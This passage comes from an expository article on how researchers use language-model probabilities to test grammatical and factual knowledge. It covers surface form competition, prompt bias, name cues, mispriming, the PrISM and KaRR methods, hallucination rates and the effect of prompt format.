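Probabilities therefore reveal grammatical knowledge best when two sentences share a message and differ only in grammar. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, none of the scores they tried separated the grammatical ones from the rest well. Even the best scores, which adjusted for length, ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical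 one at most 75% of the time.

For facts, one would want to do the reverse and keep the wording fixed while changing the message, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". This part of the account applies to facts, and it is a good reason to compare matched sentences instead of setting a threshold for what counts as known. But $P(m)$ measures how often people express a message, not whether it is true, so a true statement that people rarely make has a low $P(m)$ and a popular mistake has a high one. Changing the city also changes the word, so the comparison is also affected by how common "Sydney" and "Canberra" are in general.

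Hu and colleagues also assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. They do this to keep the mathematics simple, by counting the choice of wording as part of the message. "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" then count as two messages, so the account cannot describe how two wordings of the same answer divide its probability. Without that assumption, the probability of an error-free answer is roughly the probability of its content times the probability of its wording given that content. In the invented example, the content "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30, and the one-word wording gets five sixths of that, or 0.25.

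### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

*Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another set of pairs, the sentences differed by one word. The study tested five base models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023), and asked people to rate how plausible each sentence was.

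| Comparison | Example | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |
| Likely or unlikely, one word changed | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |

Models separated possible from impossible events almost as well as people did, but they were clearly worse at separating likely from unlikely ones. Kauf and colleagues suggest that verbs explain part of the difference. The subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation, and a model can learn this pattern from text without knowing much about shopping. Reporting bias may also explain part of it. People tend to write about unusual events and leave out ordinary ones, so unlikely events appear in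 text more often than their real frequency would suggest, while impossible events remain rare.

These results all come from comparing two sentences. A single sentence's probability depended far more on its words than on whether the event made sense. The models' scores for the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence had correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, whereas people's ratings of the possible and impossible pairs had a correlation of −0.29. Changing the words while keeping the meaning also had a large effect. For pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 and the models' scores only 0.27 to 0.56. Kauf and colleagues conclude that a sentence's raw probability cannot be used directly to measure how plausible the event is.

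Even the good results on impossible events depend on which words are compared. In *Strong Prediction*, GPT-3's probabilities closely followed plausibility ratings. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on sentences like "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp", which would make the sentence impossible. The researchers also compared "guest", which is possible but unrelated to diseases, with "medication", which is impossible but closely related. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

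Performance on these pairs never rose above chance in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the larger models tended to get worse during training. Word frequency also influenced the results, and the design did not control for it, so it may explain part of the effect. The study shows that a possible event can get a lower probability than an impossible one because its words are unrelated. It covers only base models and sentence probabilities, so it doesn't show that a post-trained model would say that medication can discover cures.

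Even a perfect estimate of likelihood would leave some knowledge out. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they gave both kinds essentially the same likelihood rating, close to zero.

### Surface form competition

Unlisted wordings can affect the result even in multiple-choice tests, where the researcher compares only the probabilities of the listed options. Holtzman and colleagues use a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model will probably give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" express much the same idea, so they compete for the same probability. This effect, which they call surface form competition, can leave the right option with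 less probability than a wrong one that has few synonyms.

Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

The correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral text, which is a short phrase suited to the test, such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes once the other is given. In an invented example, "puddle" has a probability of 0.30 after the question and 0.06 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.20 and 0.01. "Puddle" ranks higher by raw probability. But the question made "puddle" only 5 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 20 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" ranks first after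 the correction.

This result depends heavily on the small denominator. If the model had given "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.05 after the neutral text instead of 0.01, its ratio would have been 4 and "puddle" would have ranked first. Holtzman and colleagues found that probabilities estimated without any context varied wildly, so they used a phrase tied to the task.

By Bayes' rule, ranking options by this ratio is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. Right answers then no longer compete for probability, because the model scores the same question each time. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with a test about causes and effects. In one item, a bar closed either because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "it was crowded", the higher probability. The log probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16, and that of "it was 3:30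 AM" was about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second wording was about 55 times less likely, though it is an equally good reason. When the researchers instead measured the log probability of "the bar closed" after each of these two reasons, it was about −12 in both cases.

Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes, using 16 sets of questions. It gave the best or joint best score on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so they suspect that a phrase's familiarity is a good clue that it is the right answer, and the correction removes that clue.

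It is less clear that competition explains the gains. If competition were the main thing limiting the accuracy of raw probability, reversing the sentences should have helped about as much as the correction did. It did for the largest GPT-2, whose accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.0%. But the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction on the original sentences reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to less natural wording in the reversed sentences, which may be right but doesn't settle whether competition explains the gains.

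They also suggest why length normalisation works. Tokenisers tend to build vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so an answer's number of tokens roughly measures how improbable the answer is without the question. Dividing by length may therefore have partly the same effect as the correction.

### When competition can change the choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top two options and $M$ the total for all the options. Other wordings can only take their probability from the remaining $1 - M$, so competition cannot change the choice if

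$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would bring "puddle" only to 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". In the Canberra example, with Canberra and Sydney as the only options, the outside probability is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05, so competition could matter. Meeting the condition doesn't prove that it does, because most of the outside probability may have nothing to do with either city.

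Researchers can raise $M$ by showing the model the options and giving it one or two worked examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models from 2020 to 2022 on three multiple-choice tests. For models trained to follow instructions, competition could have changed the choice in at most 5% of questions when the prompt included the options and two worked examples.

Accuracy did not always rise with $M$. FLAN-T5, which was trained on instructions, was more accurate the more probability it gave to the options. Two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when they gave the options the least probability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, showing models the options without the question raised $M$ from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30% (chance is 25%). Adding the question raised $M$ by only 3 percentage points but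 accuracy by 12. So a high $M$ mostly means that the model has identified which answers are allowed, which it can do without knowing which one is right.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the correction, which divides by an option's usual probability, penalises answers that are right for many questions. For example, English is an official language of dozens of countries, so the correction would count against it in questions about any of them. The corrected choice may also differ from the one that adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would give. In their tests, the correction always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but it generally hurt the strongest models when the prompt showed them. They recommend using the correction without showing the options for base models, and showing the options without using the correction for instruction-trained models.

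Researchers still use these corrections to evaluate base models. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, compared the methods on 15 models and prescribes the mutual-information correction for three tests, including OpenBookQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the same correction for those three tests and divides by character length for several others. *OLMES* chose methods partly by which gave the highest scores. This is reasonable if the aim is to get the best performance out of a model, but some of the gain may come from lucky guesses.

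## How can a model predict the right answer without knowing the fact?

The simplest way to score points without knowing any facts is to always give the most common answer for a relation. Petroni and colleagues reported that this would earn about two thirds of BERT-large's score on LAMA. BERT-large does not follow a rule this simple, but researchers have found several shortcuts that work in a similar way.

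### Common answers and biased templates

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second set of facts, WIKI-UNI, in which the crude rule fails. It covers the same 41 relations as LAMA and is about as large, but within each relation every answer is right for the same number of subjects. Most people in LAMA were born in one of a few big cities, whereas each city in WIKI-UNI is the birthplace of the same number of people.

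| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the relation's commonest answer is right | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions that the five commonest answers cover | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| BERT-large's predictions that its own five favourites cover | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT-large's score | 30.4% | 16.5% |

A model that had stored these facts would have spread its answers evenly on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large still gave its most common answers about half the time, and its score fell by almost half, to 16.5%. Some of the fall may be because more of the questions in WIKI-UNI have rare answers, which BERT had less chance to learn about. The score is still nearly ten times what always giving the same answer would achieve, so the subject must have had some influence on the predictions.

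To see how much the template contributed, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving a prompt that amounted to "someone was born somewhere." In more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT-large's predictions when the subjects were included. Knowledge cannot explain the match, because the test used WIKI-UNI, where a model that answered every prompt correctly would give every answer equally often. The match comes from prompt bias, a tendency to give certain answers because of the template's wording, whatever the subject. Cao and colleagues call this process guided guessing: the template suggests a range of answers, and the subject shifts the choice moderately.

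A biased template can score higher than an accurate one. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA and "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template describes birthplaces rather than workplaces, but it biases the model toward cities that happen to match the answer key. An automatic search for better prompts produced this template, and such searches can easily pick up answer patterns of this kind.

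### Names that give the answer away

A model's answer can also depend on the subject's name without the model knowing the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists the native languages that BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, predicted for five French-speaking actors. It predicted French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. Someone who tested only Jean Marais would have concluded that the model knew his native language, when it had probably just recognised a French name.

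LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is the version of LAMA left after two filters remove questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. The first filter deletes every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter applies to questions about people. To test the question of Jean Marais's native language, it has BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language" and the same sentence with "Marais". If French is among the top three answers to either, the filter deletes the question. It removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

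BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested a modified BERT in which they replaced each subject's name with a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model never saw the spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that BERT-base's drop came from losing the clues in the names, and not from the deleted questions being easier for other reasons. Models that other researchers had enriched with database facts also scored lower. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that one of them, *CoLAKE*, fell from 28.8% to 20.4% on the Wikidata questions.

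The filters delete every question that BERT-base could have guessed from a name, even if it had also stored the fact. The filtered score therefore does not estimate how many of LAMA's facts the model had stored.

### Ignored negations and planted words

Ettinger's test of negation used only 72 sentences. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's templates to produce 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large gave "fly" the highest probability after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". For Wikidata relations where many subjects share an object, negation left its top answer unchanged in 45% of cases. Sometimes it responded to the negation. It correctly completed "Lexus is owned by" with Toyota, and its top answers to the negated version were Ferrari, Fiat and BMW, which all make the sentence true.

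An ignored "not" shows that an association between subject and answer can produce the prediction without any contribution from the rest of the sentence. It does not prove that the model guessed the answer to the original prompt, because a model could have stored where someone died and still fail to process the negation.

BERT can learn to avoid this failure. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences stating which adjectives did and didn't apply to 200 invented subjects. It memorised about 90% of the positive and negative sentences it saw, but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training on labelled examples, it separated true from false sentences perfectly.

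Their other experiment borrows from psychology, where a word people have just seen can influence their next answer. They took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front. Given "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large ranked "talk" above "fly". They call this mispriming and tried four versions. The figures below are for 7,034 facts from relations where many subjects share an object.

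| Planted word | Example before "Munich is located in" | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22% |
| An answer that is right for another subject | Somalia? | 48% |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large had already ranked highly | Prussia? | 60% |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? … | 41% |

On a separate set of 386 birthplaces, the third version eliminated 99.5% of the correct answers. But the prompts are odd. In real text, a sentence that follows the question "Kiev?" may well end by confirming it, so a model trained to predict text has some reason to repeat the word. In a more natural example, also from Kassner and Schütze, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of" with Antioch instead of Jerusalem.

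Mispriming causes wrong answers because the model tends to repeat nearby words. The same tendency produces a right answer by chance when the nearby word is correct. The word "Pope" in the prompt about Clement VII could have worked this way.

### Where the biases come from

All these shortcuts work because the training text, the prompts and the test questions resemble one another. A second paper by Cao, Lin and colleagues, *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), presents this as a causal diagram with 11 variables, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A test is meant to measure how the choice of model affects the score, but the diagram contains three other connections between model and score, which statisticians call backdoor paths. Each runs through a common cause, so it can raise or lower a model's score for reasons other than its ability.

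First, the wording of the prompt can help the model. People's habits of phrasing shape both the training text and the researcher's template, and a model does better when the template happens to match the phrasing in its training text. BERT-large's score on predicting which languages people speak ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% across templates with the same meaning.

The choice of name for a subject can also create the second path. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When the researchers varied the subjects' names, each of the four models they tested kept fewer than 40% of its predictions on average.

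The third path is overlap between the training text and the test. BERT trained on Wikipedia, which is closely tied to Wikidata, while GPT-2's training text excluded Wikipedia. The researchers trained both models further on 99,000 sentences, mixing Wikipedia passages linked to LAMA's facts with ordinary web text. When all the sentences came from Wikipedia, GPT-2 medium rose from 22.6% to 33.1% and BERT-large from 39.1% to 42.5%, narrowing the gap from 16.5 to 9.4 percentage points. This overlap biases a comparison of model designs, but it does less than the other two paths to weaken the claim that a correct answer reflects a stored fact, because a model that learned a fact from one of those passages has still learned it.

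Their remedy is to average a model's performance $E$ over many prompts $p$ and many ways $x$ of naming the entities, with weights that do not depend on the model:

$$P(E \mid do(M=m), R=r) = \sum_{p}\sum_{x} P(p,x)\,P(E \mid m,r,p,x)$$

The notation $do(M=m)$ means that the researchers set the model to $m$, and $R=r$ fixes the relation. In practice, the researchers sampled a few prompts and names and weighted them equally. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. With randomly chosen prompts and names, the most frequent ranking came up only 5.5% of the time. Averaging over several of each raised this to 68.5%.

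A more stable ranking was to be expected, since averages vary less than single measurements, but stability doesn't show that the ranking is right. If every reasonable template favours London as a birthplace, London keeps its advantage after averaging over templates.

### PrISM and its four kinds of prediction

Instead of adjusting a total score, one can try to sort individual predictions by how the model reached them. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, do this with a procedure called PrISM. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored where the author was born, or it may have assumed that someone with a Swedish name comes from Sweden. PrISM distinguishes four cases with three tests:

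1. Does the prediction complete a fact? It must be the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace. Words like "the" count as ordinary text continuation.
2. Is the model confident? The same answer must be among its top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. An answer that fails this test counts as guesswork.
3. Does the answer rest on a shortcut? If so, it counts as a heuristic, and if not, as exact recall.

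The third test checks whether the answer appears inside the subject's name and applies a version of the name filter from *E-BERT*. It also checks for prompt bias by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and seeing whether the answer is among the model's top ten predictions. It uses views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 as a rough sign of whether the model could have memorised the fact, with 1,000 views as the dividing line.

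The researchers built separate collections for GPT-2 XL (2019) and two sizes of Llama 2 (2023), choosing clear examples of each case instead of classifying everything. Text continuations came from Wikipedia sentences cut short before words other than a name or number. For guesswork, they used little-known subjects and kept answers that the model gave for only one paraphrase. GPT-2 XL, for example, predicted Russia as the origin of the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv. The heuristic cases all have invented subjects, such as Serok Nuvrome, for whom the model predicted Ukrainian citizenship. The exact-recall cases have popular subjects and correct, confident answers that passed all the checks. There were 191 of these for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the larger Llama 2.

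GPT-2 XL could have guessed from the name Thomas Ong that he is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname. Saynova and colleagues give this prediction as an example of exact recall, and their filter didn't flag it. They acknowledge that their filters let some doubtful cases through.

They also applied the checks to CounterFact, a dataset published by Meng and colleagues in 2022. Studies of where models store facts had used 1,209 of its items, treating them as known because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. The filters flagged 510 of these as possibly answered by heuristics: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for names and 20 for both. In another check, 365 had too few page views for memorisation to be likely. Because 172 items were in both groups, the checks flagged 703 items in total, or 58%. Only 478 clearly passed both checks, and the remaining 28 had no page-view figure.

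A warning doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that tends to place everyone in London may also have stored that Virginia Woolf was born there, and the prompt-bias filter would still flag that fact. On the other hand, CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, which rules out the confidence test, so some of the 478 may be guesses. Eight of the 1,209 "known" items contain a negation, including one where the model was marked correct for saying that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of medicine.

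### Different patterns inside the model

The four cases also look different inside the models. These models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention copies information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each position. Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, disrupts the model's representation of the subject and then restores the model's original internal states in one place at a time. If restoring a state brings back much of the answer's original probability, that state was important to the prediction.

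For exact recall, the important states were in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, where earlier work had located stored facts. For text continuation and guesswork, they were in late layers at the end of the prompt. For heuristics, no single position was decisive. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, even though about two thirds of the examples were something else. Researchers who trace only correct answers could therefore find the exact-recall pattern and wrongly conclude that it applied to every item.

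A second method blocks information from flowing from the subject to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for text continuation. For answers based on prompt bias, the probability rose, as one would expect if the subject had only been making the template's most likely answer less probable.

A small classifier that saw only the causal-tracing results identified the right case 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. This may overstate how well one can detect shortcuts, because all the heuristic cases had invented subjects and all the exact-recall cases had popular ones. The classifier may have partly learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A harder test would separate stored facts from lucky guesses about equally familiar people.

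### Three controls

These studies suggest three controls that any test of factual recall can use. The simplest is to remove or disrupt the subject. When Saynova and colleagues added random noise to the subjects in CounterFact, the right answer became more probable in 22 of the 1,209 items. Some prompts revealed the answer without the subject, such as one in which somebody professionally plays the sport of ice. This control detects prompt bias but not name cues, which disappear along with the subject.

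A model cannot have stored where an invented subject such as Serok Nuvrome is from, so a confident answer must come from the name, the template or some other association. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that none of the filters could explain. It linked a made-up Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and a Roch Chagnon with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. But questions about invented subjects have no right answers, so they can't show how often such guesses would be right for real people.

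For that, one needs an estimate of the rate of lucky guesses, and the relation's commonest answer gives a rough one. If the test misses no stored facts, the formula from the first section becomes

$$k = \frac{\text{score} - g}{1 - g}$$

where $k$ is the share of facts the model has stored and $g$ is its success rate on the others. Suppose that whenever BERT-large did not know a fact, it gave the commonest answer. Then $g$ is about 22.0% for LAMA and 1.7% for WIKI-UNI, and the formula gives a $k$ of about 11% and 15%. So although BERT-large scored almost twice as high on LAMA, it may not have stored a larger share of LAMA's facts. This is only a rough calculation, because it uses averages over all the relations and BERT-large doesn't always guess the commonest answer. Name cues would also make $g$ higher, and $k$ lower.

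### KaRR

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, build two such comparisons into one score, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio or KaRR. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, it is

$$\text{KaRR}(s,r,o) = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid s)} \times \frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

The first ratio measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the prompt specifies the relation, compared with prompts that mention the subject in all sorts of contexts. The second measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the prompt specifies the subject, compared with prompts about other subjects. The square root of their product is their geometric mean. Each probability combines many wordings, so "dramatist" counts towards "playwright" and "Swan of Avon" can replace "Shakespeare".

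In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.50 when the prompt asks for Shakespeare's occupation. The average probability of "playwright" is 0.05 over prompts that say other things about Shakespeare and 0.02 over prompts about other people's occupations. Specifying the relation therefore makes the answer 10 times as likely, and specifying the subject makes it 25 times as likely. KaRR is the geometric mean of these two ratios, √(10 × 25), or about 15.8.

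If a template gave "playwright" a probability of 0.50 for everyone, the second ratio would be 1, so KaRR would give no credit for that prompt bias. But KaRR, like Holtzman and colleagues' correction, penalises answers that are right for many subjects. An answer that averages 0.40 across all subjects can never have a second ratio above 2.5, however well the model knows the fact. Because the score uses only ratios, an answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 gains as much as one whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50, even though the model would almost never produce the first answer.

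Dong and colleagues applied KaRR to 20 models and compared several tests with human assessments on 410 facts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. KaRR scored 0.43, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's first-place rule and 0.32 for a method that used the same alternative names and wordings as KaRR. If there are no ties, 0.43 means that KaRR and the human assessments agree on the order of about 71% of pairs and disagree on the other 29%.

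A name that hints at the answer can still inflate KaRR. Suppose a model knows nothing about Jean Marais but recognises his name as French, and gives "French" a probability of 0.60 as his native language. If the average probability of "French" is 0.06 for other statements about him and 0.12 for other people's native languages, the ratios are 10 and 5, and KaRR is about 7.1 (these probabilities are invented). Dong and colleagues use this actor to illustrate a weakness of earlier tests, and they use many alternative names partly to reduce such effects. That won't help if all his names sound French. It would be better to compare him with other people who have French names. If the average for them were 0.55, the second ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.1.

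### Guessing when a model could abstain

LAMA gives a model no way to say that it doesn't know, as Kassner and Schütze pointed out. Today's chat systems can decline to answer, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether they do. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and covers a wide range of topics. Besides accuracy, it reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

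$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct answers}}$$

A model's hallucination rate is how often, when it fails to get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of, for example, admitting that it doesn't know. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. So out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong.

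Rates differ widely among newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October the firm measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon also led the test overall at the time, so a model doesn't have to guess freely to do well on it.

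The firm interprets the rate as a tendency to guess, but some wrong answers may instead be popular mistakes that the model has learned and can repeat as confidently as facts. The rate also leaves out the questions a model got right, so it covers a different set of questions for each model, and those left for a very knowledgeable model are probably harder.

The rate also excludes lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers, but it can help to estimate how many there are. Suppose two models each get 500 of 1,000 questions right, and one guess in ten succeeds (all invented figures). A model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 295 of the other 500 questions, and a model with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 20. If all the wrong answers are failed guesses, about 33 of the first model's correct answers were lucky, compared with about 2 of the second's.

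## How much does the form of the prompt matter?

A researcher can use at least five prompt formats to test whether a model has stored the capital of Australia. All of them test the same fact, but each also requires the model to do something unrelated to Australia.

| Format | Example | Requirement besides the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital of Australia is" | The answer must be the likeliest next text |
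| Question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | The model must reply with an answer, in a form that the scoring recognises |
| Question with worked examples | The same question after two solved ones about France and Japan | The model must follow the pattern without repeating an earlier answer |
| True-or-false judgment | "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?" | The model must check a statement and turn the result into a label |
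| Request for the likeliest next word | "Which word would most likely follow 'The capital of Australia is'?" | The model must understand the request, work out a prediction for the quoted words and report it |

Sentence completion suits base models, but some of the probability goes to sensible continuations other than the answer. A question makes those continuations less likely, though a base model may respond with another question, because questions often come in lists. Post-trained models do answer, but often in a full sentence. Worked examples show a base model what kind of text should follow, but they also put other answers, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", into the prompt, and the model may repeat them. Kassner and Schütze showed that BERT easily repeats misleading words placed nearby.

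A true-or-false question contains a proposed answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. The test must also include false statements, because a model that always replies "true" gets every true statement right.

The last format is a metalinguistic prompt, because it asks the model about a sentence instead of having the model continue it. It is an odd way to test a fact, because people do write sentences like "The capital of Australia is a planned city". A model that had stored the fact that Canberra is the capital and understood the request could therefore answer "a" and fail.

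### Asking for a probability instead of measuring it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether models' answers to metalinguistic prompts match the probabilities the models compute. They used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. Five of the six models had some training on instructions. For each of four tasks, Hu and Levy used one direct measurement and three metalinguistic prompts.

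| Task | Direct measurement | Metalinguistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Ask for the likeliest next word |
| Choose between two words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Name both words and ask which is likelier |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Ask of each sentence separately whether it is good English |
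| Compare two sentences | The same as for judging one sentence | Show both sentences and ask which is better |

The direct measurement nearly always did best. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when the prompt described it as a helpful writing assistant. Models also judged grammar better when they were given both sentences together than when they were given one at a time. The further a task and its prompt were from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the measured probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not show that a model lacks the knowledge in question.

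That conclusion carries over to facts, but the advantage of direct measurement may not. The first task scores the probability of the word that came next, which is what training had optimised, so direct measurement was very likely to do better. The grammar tasks also favour it, because the two sentences are almost identical apart from the error. For a fact, the next-token probability reflects too many other things to be the standard for checking a question, and a plain question may well be the better test. A plain question about Australia is also not metalinguistic, so Hu and Levy's results don't apply to it directly.

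They also suggest that string probabilities could represent a model's competence (the linguists' term for underlying knowledge), and that its answers to prompts could represent its performance. If we applied this to facts, a habit of phrasing would count as part of what the model knows.

Direct measurement also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI provided no token probabilities for either model. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped letting users look up the probability for a token of their choice in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

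### Smaller models lose more

Developmental psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect weaker models more than stronger ones.

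Researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared direct measurements with metalinguistic prompts. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared choosing an answer with producing one. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting.

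In all four areas, the gap between the easier and the harder format tended to shrink as models grew, and the effect was statistically reliable in all but the trick questions. The main exception was the Pythia models, whose gap stayed roughly constant on several tasks, perhaps because they had trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. Hu and Frank also tested one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten stages of its training. Its directly measured word predictions stopped improving early, while its answers to the metalinguistic prompt kept getting better.

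Part of the pattern for choosing and producing could come from guessing. Suppose a model with no ability picks the right one of two answers 50% of the time and writes it without being shown the options 2% of the time, while an able model scores 95% and 90% (all invented figures). Hu and Frank measured these gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The gap is then 3.9 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, even though the first has no ability for the harder format to mask. Guessing doesn't explain the grammar result, because a guesser scores 50% in both formats there.

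If the effect holds for facts, it distorts comparisons between models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model and a large one have each stored 500 of 1,000 facts and neither guesses. If a question format misses half of the small model's stored facts and a tenth of the large one's, they score 25% and 45%. A reader would conclude that the large model had stored nearly twice as much. In the formula from the first section, the format raises $m$, the share of stored facts that the test misses, more for the small model than for the large one.

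Neither study tested whether the gap between formats differs for facts. Hu and Levy measured mostly knowledge of language, and so did half of Hu and Frank's tasks. The gap could be larger or smaller for facts, because almost every sentence in the training text gives a model practice in grammar, whereas a rare fact may appear only a few times and in a few wordings.

### Plausibility before and after instruction training

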